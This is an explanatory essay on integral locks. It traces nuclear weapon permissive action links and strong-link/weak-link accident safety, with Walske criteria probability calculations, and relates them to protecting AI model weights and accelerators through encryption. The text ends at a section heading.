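# Integral locks: making tampering disable the capability, from nuclear weapons to AI weights and accelerators

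## What it means for a lock to be part of the thing it protects

An integral lock is a lock that nobody can remove or bypass without losing the capability it guards. The best-documented examples are in American nuclear weapons, where engineers have tried since the early 1960s to build warheads that a thief could take but not detonate. The same idea now appears in proposals for protecting the files that hold trained AI models and the chips that run them.

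An intruder can defeat any lock by picking it or bypassing it. Picking means opening the lock as the owner would, with a copied key or a guessed code, while bypassing means making the thing it protects work with the lock still shut. Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons*, drew this distinction for every lock from a car's ignition switch to the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. They report that PAL designers saw bypassing as the real challenge from the start. A longer code and a limit on wrong guesses make picking much harder, but they don't stop an intruder from bypassing the lock. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, one of the US weapons laboratories, set out to make a weapon that would become unusable if someone interfered with its lock, rather than trying to make the lock indestructible.

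An integral lock, as defined above, protects a *capability* rather than the hardware itself. A PAL protects a weapon's ability to produce a nuclear explosion, so it can succeed even if a thief keeps every piece of the weapon. The loss of that ability can be reversed with the right facilities. Stein and Feaver describe a weapon that has disabled itself as permanently inoperative, but they add that it must then go back to the weapons plant for reassembly, so the loss is permanent for anyone without a weapons plant. The protection any integral lock provides probably depends in the same way on what the person holding the object can rebuild or replace. The definition doesn't cover picking the lock, and anyone who has the code can open it.

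A padlock on a car door can be removed without affecting how the car runs. An immobiliser, by contrast, is a check inside the engine controller, the small computer that times the fuel and spark, and it keeps the engine from starting until it detects the owner's key. Removing the controller removes the check, but the engine can't run without the fuel and spark that the controller times. The immobiliser is therefore an integral lock as long as a working replacement controller is hard to get.

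A nuclear weapon has more places for such a check than a car does. Brewer (2018) describes a notional weapon in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*. (He works at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads.) At the center is fissile material, arranged so that it cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction by itself. Chemical explosive surrounds it. A firing circuit delivers electrical energy to detonators, which set off the explosive, and the explosive squeezes the fissile material until a chain reaction takes hold. A designer can interrupt this sequence at several points, or arrange for one of the parts to fail.

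### Locks that stand outside the weapon

Many locks used on nuclear weapons are not integral, and the early American programme used several as stopgaps. In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum that became the basis of *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the White House order to fit PALs to weapons assigned to NATO. Wiesner described a mechanical combination lock for bombs that could not easily take a built-in one. It covered the socket that receives an arming plug, and the plug itself was kept in a "self-destruct" safe. Both measures lock away something the weapon needs but leave the weapon itself unchanged, so the bomb works as before once the plug is in place.

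When General Maxwell Taylor visited the laboratories in 1962 as Kennedy's military adviser, Sandia had a simple combination lock of this sort nearly ready for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. In *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, Taylor (1962) judged that it would delay an intruder capable of taking the warhead apart by two to four hours. Livermore's scheme was meant to stop tampering as well as misuse, but he wrote that it would take several years and could not be retrofitted to older weapons.

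A delay of two to four hours may or may not be enough, depending on who is coming to respond. Like an alarm, a lock that only delays an intruder leaves the protected thing in working order and relies on someone else to stop him. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020) describes physical security as a system in which sensors detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, barriers slow him down, and armed forces use the time to defeat him. This works around a guarded bunker but helps little once the weapon is in another country, the case the Livermore approach tried to cover.

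A lock on the launcher is easier to mistake for an integral one. American missile crews need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one for a pre-arming circuit. The codes act on the missile or the aircraft, however, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists them as features of the weapon system, separately from PALs and other devices in the warhead. The security researcher Steven Bellovin explained why this matters in a message to a cryptography mailing list. A former launch officer had written that the secret code for American missiles was once eight zeros, and Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the story was about launch controls and had been taken for a story about PALs. If somebody detaches a warhead from its missile, the launch control stays behind with the missile.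 The PAL goes with the warhead, because it sits inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier. (Bellovin calls the launcher's lock a "use control system". The Pentagon uses "use control" for the whole family, PALs included.)

If an object might change hands, a lock is useful only if it goes with the object. The placement of the lock on American weapons followed from the threat, which according to Bellovin was physical capture. Some weapons were in the hands of allies, and others were so close to the West German border that an invading army might overrun them in the first days of a war.

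### Integration and destruction

People who describe PALs tend to conflate two properties, integration and destruction. Integration means that the device cannot work until the lock has supplied or completed something. Destruction means that tampering ruins a part the device needs. The two are easy to confuse because modern American warheads can have both, but they are engineered separately, and a device can have either one alone.

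In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of producing American warheads, recommended an electromechanical lock for bombs and longer-range missiles. The lock was integrated into the weapon, which would not operate until the lock received a preset number, but it did no damage if somebody worked around it. Wiesner, who passed the recommendation on to Kennedy, wrote in his memorandum to the White House that full protection against forcible seizure would need further development, to make sure that a weapon destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. If a lock is integrated but destroys nothing, an intruder still has all the original parts and can spend whatever time he has getting them to work without it, so the protection depends on how difficult that repair is.

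A device can also destroy what it protects without being part of how that thing works. The Department of Defense handbook describes an "active protection system", which senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them, and a "command disablement system", which a person triggers to make the warhead inoperable without violence. Neither involves a code for the user, and neither is on every weapon. A warhead with active protection but no PAL would work for anybody who used it in the ordinary way and left the casing alone. Banks use a similar arrangement in cash boxes that ruin the notes with dye if a robber forces the box. A banknote does not need the box to be money.

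Integration matters more to the definition than destruction. A mechanism that only destroys is not a lock, because it doesn't distinguish the authorised user from anyone else. Integration can be enough by itself if the missing piece is too hard to reconstruct. This is hard to achieve in a machine, because a competent engineer can usually work out what a missing part did. Adding destruction is therefore appealing, because it makes the repair harder.

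Protection that must detect tampering and respond to it also adds a weakness, because it can fail to act or act when it should not. Brewer separates passive safety features, such as a physical barrier, which are already in a safe state, from active ones, such as an air bag, which must do something at the right moment. He was writing about accidents, but the distinction also applies to tampering. A function that is missing until the code arrives is passive protection. A sensor that has to detect an intruder and trigger a destructive charge or an erasure is active. Insiders at the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories speak of the "always/never" rule, that a weapon must always work when its owner wants it to and never otherwise. A false alarm that destroys parts breaks the "always" half of the rule, because it disables a weapon its owner may need.

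### Accidents and adversaries

Here, safety means protection against accidents, and security means protection against a determined person. The Department of Defense handbook includes "unauthorized actions" in its definition of safety, and it divides protection against people into security, which keeps them away from the weapon, and use control, which stops them from using it. The department's directive on the surety of nuclear weapon systems, *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), separates accidents from deliberate acts more clearly. Its first standard is that a weapon that is in an accident or has been jettisoned by its crew must not produce a nuclear yield. Its second concerns the deliberate arming, launching or releasing of a weapon.

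Safety and use control should be kept apart because they call for different evidence. Engineers can estimate the probability of a crash or a lightning strike, at least roughly, and set a limit on it. The handbook requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a million for each credible accident. Its pages on use control contain no such number, and it is hard to see how they could. Someone tampering with a weapon studies the wiring first and picks the weakest point, so an average over all the things that might happen is of little use in predicting what that person will do.

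The same part can also protect well against accidents but badly against theft. American warheads contain strong links, rugged switches that block electrical energy until they receive a specific pattern of pulses. To prevent accidents, the pattern doesn't have to be secret; it only has to be one that fire or static electricity will not reproduce. But a publicly known pattern gives no protection against a thief, so a strong link is a poor substitute for a PAL, even though the two may look alike on a diagram.

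Use control and safety still cannot be designed separately. The 1996 Department of Defense manual calls them "inseparable" and requires designers to check every use control feature against the safety requirements. This seems sensible because some of those features are meant to break parts inside a warhead.

### What interference can set off

To engineers who protect computers against physical attack, *tamper evidence* means that interference leaves a trace, *tamper resistance* means that interference is difficult, and *tamper response* means that interference triggers an action, such as erasing a secret or disabling a part. *Physical Security Attacks & Defenses* (Weingart, 1999), a set of slides from IBM's research centre, lists holographic seals and paint that bleeds as examples of evidence, guards and weight as examples of resistance, and zeroisation, the erasure of secret data, as a response.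 It also treats detection as a separate category, with membranes around the device and sensors for temperature, radiation and voltage, since a device cannot respond to something it has not sensed.

Tamper evidence is useful when an inspector will check the device later and the owner can still act on what the inspector finds, which is why international inspectors rely on seals. If a warhead has been stolen, the owner learns nothing new from a broken seal. Tamper resistance delays the thief, as Sandia's combination lock does. Only tamper response changes what the thief ends up with, so it is the one that corresponds to destruction. None of the three is a lock in itself, since a device can erase its secrets as soon as someone drills into it and still have no way to check who is allowed to use it.

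### Weights, accelerators and keys

An AI model's capability is mostly in its *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training. The rest of the model is a comparatively short program that specifies how to combine them. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

An *accelerator* is a chip that does arithmetic fast enough to train or run such a model, usually a graphics processor (GPU) in a data centre. Accelerators are physical objects with parts that can break, and in this respect they are more like a warhead than the weights are. But an accelerator does not retain a model's ability once the weights are removed, and the weights can run on other similar chips.

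*Encryption* uses a *key*, a short secret number, to turn a file into what looks like random noise. Anyone with the key can recover the file exactly, but a well-encrypted file is useless without it, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. Owners often keep keys in a hardware security module. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as a physical computing device that safeguards and manages keys, and one of the entry's definitions describes the protection as tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant.

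Encryption comes closer to pure integration than anything in a warhead. An encrypted file is useless without its key, and it has no wiring to trace and no missing part whose purpose an engineer could infer. It is also easy to destroy. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, and erasing every copy of it makes two terabytes of encrypted weights unreadable.

Ordinarily, a model cannot run while it is encrypted. The accelerator needs the unencrypted weights to compute, so they exist somewhere in the machine while the model runs, and an unencrypted copy existed before anyone encrypted it. Erasing the key makes the encrypted file useless but leaves any such copy untouched. Livermore's designers did not have this problem, because the warhead their lock could disable was the only thing in the thief's hands that could explode. When the capability is a file, it is less clear what the lock should disable.

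## Strong links and weak links: how a weapon is made to fail safe in an accident

Warhead designers can choose which part to disable, and American engineers have published a good deal about how they make that choice when the danger is an accident. Their method, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), keeps stray energy away from the parts that could set off the weapon. It also relies on a part the weapon needs in order to work, designed to break before that protection does. Sandia developed ENDS in the late 1960s and early 1970s, after several accidents showed how much of the earlier safety analysis was guesswork.

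### Why the earlier approach failed

Crews kept the fissile material for early nuclear bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because there was no weapon until somebody assembled one. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the nuclear material was not inside the bomb.

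Assembly took time, and as the cold war went on planners feared a surprise attack that would leave them none. From 1952 a motor-driven screw could insert the capsule. This saved the crew a job, but Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that an accident that ran the motor could now assemble the weapon. From 1957 factories sealed the fissile material inside the weapon permanently. Wolfgang (2012) explains in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that they did this because sealed weapons were easier to maintain, nobody had to handle a capsule in flight, and the weapons could go on missiles, which have no crew to insert one. But a sealed weapon is always fully assembled, so its safety now depended on its electrical system.

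In the 1950s that system relied mostly on switches and wide air gaps between circuits. Motors running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply opened and closed the switches. A damaged aircraft's cables also carry 28 volts, and Plummer and Greenwood write that in a fire this voltage can reach a safety device relatively easily. The switches were also not very dependable in ordinary handling. Donnell reports that between 1961 and 1981, 25 of the "ready/safe" switches that interrupted the firing lines operated when they should not have, because of faulty equipment or human error.

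On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. One fell free and broke apart on the ground. The other's parachute opened, and it landed with little damage. Neither exploded. The bomb with the parachute is more worrying for a designer, because it had gone through much of what a bomb goes through in an attack. A switch that closes when a bomb falls from an aircraft can't protect against this kind of accident.

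In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire. Parts of all five nuclear weapons on board burned. Wolfgang notes that the weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not planned for. Donnell concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in a single accident, possibly in the worst order.

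Analysts had calculated the chance that an accident would set off a weapon, using large probability tables, fault trees and computer models. But they assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw, because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short to ground might instead cause further damage elsewhere. Donnell reports that when engineers later tested cables, circuit boards and safety switches in accident conditions, the parts behaved unpredictably and could let electricity through to the circuits that charge the weapon for firing.

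Policy changed after two more B-52 crashes. In January 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the chemical explosive in two of its four bombs went off on the ground. In January 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Of the 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, only these two spread nuclear material widely. None of the 32 produced even a partial nuclear explosion, which is somewhat reassuring, but 32 accidents are too few to show that the chance of one was as low as one in a million.

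### What the Walske criteria require

On 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission. He chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which could impose requirements on the design of nuclear weapons. Engineers still call the limits in his letter the Walske criteria, and Wolfgang reprints their wording. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

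- one in a billion over the lifetime of a weapon, in normal conditions;
- one in a million for each exposure or accident, in abnormal conditions.

The two limits have different units. The one-in-a-million limit applies once an accident has happened, so it doesn't account for how rare crashes are. If each of the 32 accidents had involved one weapon that exactly met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion among them would have been about 3 in 100,000.

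Conditions are "normal" if the weapon should still be fully reliable afterwards, and "abnormal" if nobody expects it to be. A document for each type of weapon, the stockpile-to-target sequence, describes both. The earlier tension between "always" and "never" largely disappears in an accident, because a weapon that has been through a fire no longer has to work and designers may therefore let the fire ruin it.

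The letter covers only detonations caused by malfunctioning components, before the weapon has received its pre-arming signal and while no signals are reaching it except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. It doesn't cover detonations caused by a person who sends the real signals, and it sets no limit on the scattering of nuclear material, which happened at Palomares and Thule. The weapons laboratories define a "nuclear detonation" as a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. Brewer's 2018 briefing lists much looser limits for a weapon already on its way to the target, 1 in 1,000 for a bomb and 1 in 10,000 for a missile warhead, which apply until the firing circuit arms.

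### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

ENDS rests on three principles, each of which makes up for a weakness in the one before it. *Isolation* means putting the parts needed for a nuclear detonation inside an *exclusion region*, a space enclosed by a barrier that blocks energy. The barrier only has to block enough energy to prevent a nuclear yield above the four-pound threshold. Plummer and Greenwood note that a perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe but useless, since some energy has to get in to fire it.

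So the barrier needs a gate, and the gate must not open by accident. *Incompatibility* means that the gate opens only to a kind of energy or information that an accident will not produce. Wolfgang's example of an opening signal to avoid is 440-volt, three-phase power, because it is a common commercial supply that a weapon on a damaged truck could touch.

Barriers and gates will fail if a fire is hot enough or lasts long enough. *Inoperability* means that some part essential to firing the weapon fails permanently before they do.

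Analysts using the old models had to predict how the whole weapon would behave in each accident they could imagine. Under ENDS, they need to predict the behavior of only the few parts that make up the barrier, the gates and the deliberately vulnerable component. If those parts behave predictably, the weapon stays safe whatever the wiring outside the exclusion region does, even if it delivers full firing power to the barrier. Donnell calls the result *assured safety*, meaning that energy that could fire the weapon stays out until the weapon is irreversibly unable to fire. The definition doesn't refer to any particular accident, which is sensible because the designers had not foreseen what happened at Bunker Hill.

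### The strong link and its signal

The gate is the *strong link*, which forms part of the barrier while it is shut and provides a path for energy once it opens. Plummer and Greenwood divide it into four elements: motors or solenoids that drive it, a pattern discriminator that checks their movements, an energy control element that opens or blocks the path, and a monitor that reports the link's status. Strong links are mechanical, mostly because engineers can predict how metal will behave in a crash much better than how a circuit will.

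Simple electrical power can drive the motors, so an accident may well make them move. The discriminator protects the gate by requiring two independent drivers to move in one specified order. Each movement is an *event*, and engineers call the required pattern, which often has 24 events, a *unique signal*. With two possible events at each step, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, patterns. A source producing events entirely at random would therefore have about one chance in 17 million of producing the right one on a single attempt.

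Stray signals are not entirely random, however. A loose wire may repeat the same event, and an alternating current may produce a regular alternation, so a long row of identical events is far more likely to occur by accident than one chance in 16.8 million. Designers analyse each candidate pattern against such signals. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) gives an example pattern from a 1991 Sandia report, with twelve events of each type in irregular runs of one to four. Plummer and Greenwood put the odds of an accidental match at far less than one in a million.

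Most strong links also allow only one attempt. After a wrong event the mechanism locks, and further signals neither advance it nor return it to the start. Suppose a damaged circuit produces a thousand random events a second. If the strong link kept accepting events until the most recent 24 matched the correct sequence, the circuit would have about one chance in 280 of opening it within a minute. With lock-up, half of all random signals fail at the first event, and the circuit's total chance of opening the link stays at one in 17 million, however long it runs.

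A safety pattern need not be secret, but its length gives no protection if the weapon or the aircraft already stores it. A fault in a box that held all 24 events could send them in the right order. Brewer therefore recommends that no machine store the pattern that expresses human intent, whether in memory or as a rule for generating it, and that at least two distinct human actions provide it. He suggests asking which parts of the system would need to be modified if the pattern changed. Those parts probably already hold some of the information.

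A weapon typically has two strong links in series, each opened by its own pattern, so energy has to pass through both. In the first generation, one link opened to a pattern expressing human intent and the other to a pattern tied to the weapon's trajectory. The bomb that fell at Goldsboro went through something like a real trajectory, but no one had expressed an intent to use it.

*Stronglinks*, an article in Sandia's newspaper, Lab News, describes the strong links in the W76-1, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. An accelerometer closes several circuits only if the missile's boost phase goes as it should. Next come two strong links, one with an electrical shutter and one with a magnetic shutter, and each needs its own signal. When both are open, energy from a battery flows into a capacitor, which stores it until it goes to the detonators. The electrical strong link has 250 pieces,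 which people assemble by hand, sometimes under a microscope.

### The weak link

The capacitor at the end of that path is a common choice for the *weak link*, the part that fails first, because the weapon can't detonate without it. A fuse that only signalled a fire, or cut off a circuit the weapon didn't need, would leave the weapon able to explode. The failure also has to be permanent. If the capacitor recovered as it cooled, the fire might leave a working weapon with two ruined strong links.

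Designers therefore build the capacitor from materials with a low melting temperature. In Donnell's published example, the capacitor fails at 300 °F (about 150 °C) and the strong link at 1,100 °F (about 590 °C). In a jet-fuel fire the inside of the capacitor melts, and after that no current can fire the detonators through it, even if the strong links fail later. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the capacitor to an ice-cream bar, and calls the order in which they fail the "thermal race".

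He also works through two notional accidents that show why a weapon needs both kinds of link. In one, a live power line falls across a damaged warhead. With little heat, the weak link stays intact, so the two strong links alone must keep the current out. In the other, there is also a fuel fire. The strong links eventually soften, and nobody can predict how well they will hold, but by then the weak link has melted and disabled the weapon.

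This protection is passive because it relies on a material's melting point and needs no sensor or battery. This also lets it disable a weapon irreversibly with little risk of doing so by mistake, because a weapon in storage does not reach 150 °C.

### Which part fails first

Sandia's analysts call it *loss of assured safety* when the strong link fails before the weak link. The simplest calculation of its probability needs only a little statistics.

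No two capacitors fail at exactly the same temperature, and neither do two strong links. Suppose that the weak link's failure temperature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean mW and standard deviation sW, and the strong link's follows one with mean mS and standard deviation sS. Suppose also that the two are independent, and that both links are always at the same temperature while the fire heats them. Then the strong link fails first exactly when its failure temperature happens to be the lower one. The difference between the two temperatures is itself normally distributed. Its mean is mS − mW, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The probability that it falls below zero is

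P = Φ(−(mS − mW) / √(sS² + sW²)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In an invented example, the weak link fails at 250 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 30 °C, and the strong link at 450 °C, with a standard deviation of 40 °C. The means are 200 °C apart and the combined standard deviation is √(900 + 1,600) = 50 °C, so the margin is four standard deviations. The strong link fails first about 3 times in 100,000.

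Now suppose that a jet of flame hits the strong link directly and keeps it 100 °C hotter than the weak link. The strong link will then fail when the weak link is 100 °C cooler than before, which halves the margin. With two standard deviations left, the probability that the strong link fails first is about 2 in 100, some 700 times higher than before, even though both parts are as good as they were.

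| Strong link hotter than weak link by | Margin, in standard deviations | Chance that the strong link fails first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 4 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 50 °C | 3 | about 1.3 in 1,000 |
| 100 °C | 2 | about 2 in 100 |
| 150 °C | 1 | about 16 in 100 |

The table shows why designers want the two links side by side. A better capacitor helps little if the fire reaches it late. A smaller fire can also be more dangerous than a fiercer one, as Donnell notes of accident conditions in general. A fire that surrounds the weapon heats both links, whereas a smaller one on the wrong side may heat only the strong link.

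Plummer and Greenwood report that in first-generation designs the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, and that certain local hot spots could compromise a strong link before the capacitor had permanently failed. A second-generation device from Livermore nearly eliminates this problem by combining the strong and weak links. It blocks detonation by holding a small pellet of explosive out of line between the detonator and the main charge. The pellet is also the thermal weak link, so there is very little distance over which the temperature could differ.

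The simple formula covers only the special case of a constant temperature difference between the two links, which real fires don't maintain. Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2004) derive the general formula in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Temperature Dependent Systems*, a Sandia report. They start from two curves that give each link's temperature throughout the fire. For every temperature at which the strong link might fail, they find when it gets that hot and use the weak link's temperature at that moment to calculate the chance that the weak link is still intact. The probability of loss of assured safety is the sum of these chances, each weighted by how likely the strong link is to fail at that temperature.

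In one example from Helton and colleagues, the weak link fails at 310 °C on average (standard deviation 8 °C) and the strong link at 560 °C (standard deviation 18 °C). If both heated equally, the margin would be nearly 13 standard deviations, and the simple formula would put the probability of the strong link failing first at around 10⁻³⁷. That figure isn't credible, because anything the formula leaves out will be more likely. Helton and colleagues get 1.5 in 100,000 instead, because in their fire the strong link heats up faster. According to their curves, the strong link reaches 560 °C after about 15 minutes, only about three minutes after the weak link passes 310 °C. The weak link is then at only about 380 °C. The curves are made up, but they chose them to resemble the results of real heating calculations.

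Their method assumes at first that a link fails as soon as it reaches its failure temperature. *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2007) drops this assumption and lets each link take some time to fail. A delay improves safety if it is in the strong link but reduces it if it is in the weak link. In the fire just described, a capacitor that took two minutes to melt through would use up most of the three-minute margin. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2022) covers links that may degrade first and fail only later.

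When there are several links of each kind, the analysts also have to decide what counts as losing the race. The 2004 report calculates one version in which the race is lost if a single strong link fails before any weak link does, and another in which it is lost only if all the strong links fail first. The second version better fits two strong links in series, because energy has to get past both. The first, stricter version might still be prudent if there is some doubt about whether the second link would hold without the first.

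A weapon can lose assured safety without exploding. If the strong links fail first, it could in principle still fire, but only if the right energy also reached the right place before the weak link melted. Helton and colleagues state that their figure is not the probability that the system will operate. Multiplying it by some small number to account for everything else that would have to go wrong would repeat the mistake of analysts in the 1950s, who thought they knew how a half-burnt weapon would behave.

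The failure temperatures are also uncertain, especially for parts that have rarely been burned. In *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/ Strong Link Systems*, Brooks, Darby and Helton study the margins in time and temperature for one weak link and two strong links. They use evidence theory, which gives an upper and a lower bound on a probability where the data don't justify a single value. This seems more appropriate than a bell curve for estimating a one-in-a-million chance, because a bell curve fitted to a few dozen tests gives almost no reliable information about its far tails.

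### Why two links are not automatically a thousand times better than one

Nobody can verify the one-in-a-million requirement by testing. According to Brewer's 2018 briefing, engineers would have to run about 700 tests without a failure to be only 50 per cent confident that a safety subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand accidents, and those tests would cover only one set of conditions. By the same arithmetic, one in a million would take about 700,000 tests. These tests destroy the hardware, and the laboratories will never build that many warheads.

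Designers get round this by multiplication. They build two subsystems for accidents, each good to one in a thousand, and put them in series. If the two fail independently, both will fail in one accident out of a million. For normal conditions they add a third subsystem, again good to one in a thousand, which brings the figure to one in a billion. (An accident may well destroy the third one, so it doesn't count towards the one-in-a-million limit.)

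This calculation assumes that the two links fail independently. Suppose that each strong link fails in one accident out of a thousand, and that 1 per cent of those failures have a cause that defeats both links. That shared cause defeats both links in 10 accidents out of a million. Independent failures of both links, the case the designers calculated, add about 1 more. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

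Improving the links helps less when some failures have a shared cause. If each link became ten times more reliable and 1 per cent of failures still had a shared cause, the chance of both links failing independently would fall by a factor of a hundred, but the chance of both failing from a shared cause would fall only by a factor of ten. If each link fails one time in a thousand, shared causes must account for fewer than one in a thousand of those failures to stay within the limit. No test programme could establish this, because it would need to observe thousands of failures of a part that almost never fails.

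Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, distinguishes two ways that several parts can fail together. In a *common-mode* failure, the parts fail in a similar manner from the same cause, as when a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open. In a *common-cause* failure, one cause may make the parts fail quite differently. When lightning strikes a system, for example, one part may short out, another melt, another burn, and a solenoid move to an unsafe position. Making the two strong links different, one electrical and one magnetic, protects well against a faulty design or procedure that would ruin two identical links, but less well against lightning.

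Fire is the most obvious common cause of failure. Two strong links next to each other in the same burning fuel will both fail eventually, whatever their mechanisms, and the one-in-a-million figure then has no basis. The weak link is designed to fail first and disable the weapon, so the strong links have to be independent only until then.

Limited space inside a warhead restricts how independent its two strong links can be. Plummer and Greenwood write that each should ideally have its own weak link and its own way of passing on energy, but that this is not always possible because there is too little room and few parts are acceptable as weak links. Brewer suggests other differences between the strong links, such as timing. One of his examples pairs a damped interlock that takes ten seconds to move with a spring-loaded one that latches again unless it operates within 300 milliseconds, so a single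 jolt is unlikely to operate both.

People also overestimate independence, and Brewer's 2009 slides list several reasons why. Two inspectors with the same faulty training will miss the same defect. Someone who checks a colleague's work doesn't expect to find mistakes and so finds fewer. Adding inspectors may even encourage a factory to speed up production. These organisational failures can put the same flaw into both strong links.

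Brewer concludes that where data are sparse, independence is a judgement that engineers have to defend with arguments about function, timing and physical separation. He says that the laboratories *assert* that a weapon meets the Walske criteria, based on sound physics, limited testing, quality control and expert opinion. A separate department at Sandia, set up in 1968 with its own funding and managers, exists to challenge those assertions. "One in a million" is therefore best read as a design target supported by reasoned argument, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a measured failure rate.

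### Which weapons have these devices

Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons still in the American stockpile had no strong links operated by a unique signal, while the newest had second-generation ones. They don't name the older types. Some weapons had entered service about 30 years earlier, before the first generation of strong links, which dated from about 25 years earlier. Sandia Lab News puts the first strong links in the 1960s, perhaps because it counts from the first designs. Refitting the older weapons was difficult because their firing systems had no space for the devices, and Sandia was working on smaller ones.

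By 2011 the concern had moved from missing devices to ageing ones. Donnell wrote that many safety components in the stockpile were still first-generation devices from the 1970s, the generation with the hot-spot problem, though he didn't say which weapons still had that weakness. Sandia Lab News reported that the Kansas City Plant had built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1, and that new strong links would go into modernised versions of the W88 missile warhead and the B61 bomb.

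Wolfgang, who worked on the W76-1, wrote in 2012 that all modern weapon systems in the American stockpile follow the ENDS principles. He may have meant every weapon in service, but "modern" could exclude some. A weapon can also follow the principles without having the latest hardware, as the first-generation devices in Donnell's account show.

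## Weapons that disable themselves when someone tampers with the lock

A weak link disables a burning warhead because fire heats everything near it. But a thief can work at room temperature, leave the fragile capacitor intact because he needs it, and look for the place where the circuit is easiest to bypass.

The thermal race calculation doesn't help against an attacker, because it gives the odds for a fire that starts in an arbitrary place. The attacker will try to make the strong link fail first, and if he breaks a part he needs, he can look for a replacement.

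Some descriptions credit weak links with more than this. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, any force strong enough to pass the strong link will rupture the weak link. Crawford's 2023 essay *nuclear safety* counts weak links as a defence against anyone who forces the exclusion region open. Both are probably right about an intruder with a crowbar, but a patient intruder may need very little force. Crawford may also use "weak link" to mean more than a part that melts, since he treats the deliberate disabling of a weapon as a special case of a weak link.

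To stop a person, designers need to find a step that every intruder must take, whatever tools he brings. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, advises computer engineers to do the same by finding the one path that everybody has to take and blocking it. If the lock is inside the weapon, every intruder has to get inside the weapon to reach it.

### Moving the lock inward

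The coded switch in the first PALs began as a safety device. Most warheads already had sensors that kept the arming circuits open until they detected something like a flight (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*). A nuclear demolition charge doesn't fly, so it needed some other distinctive signal. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could close in response to a series of pulses, which Stevens calls "a code, but not in a cryptographic sense".

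Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. That December he went to Europe with members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The members came back worried about how little control American custodians had over weapons assigned to allied units, and Agnew saw that the switch might help.

But a switch meant to guard against accidents, such as lightning strikes, does not have to stop a person from wiring around it. Dan Caldwell wrote in a 1987 article in the journal *Survival* that the first PALs were simply attached to a weapon's electrical circuitry. Designers recognised that an intruder could wire around them fairly easily.

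In a memorandum of January 1961, Agnew proposed putting the decoder in a relatively inaccessible part of the weapon. A cable would connect it to a connector near the surface, where the crew would enter the code, and the decoder would hold the arming circuits open until it received the right signal. An intruder would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together to bypass the decoder.

This memorandum predates the first PALs in service, so the move inward was less orderly than Caldwell's account suggests. Haste may be one reason. Stevens reports that Air Force units received the first devices as kits about seven months after the funding came through, and a kit for an existing weapon has to go where there is room.

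Designers later buried the switches deeper and, Bellovin notes, gave some of them false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. This works only as long as the manual is hard to get. In 1961, Stevens had examined the manuals for two thermonuclear weapons and the number of copies planned. He concluded that the manuals' extreme detail about circuits was an Achilles heel.

Distance and disguise slow a bypass, but an intruder with enough time still ends up with a working weapon. Caldwell describes a different protection in the more recent PALs, a skin that encloses either the PAL or the entire weapon. Penetrating the skin automatically damages the weapon beyond repair, so it cannot be detonated. The skin protects against tampering the way the capacitor protects against fire, because the intruder cannot avoid the step that ruins the weapon.

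### Why the weapon had to be sealed first

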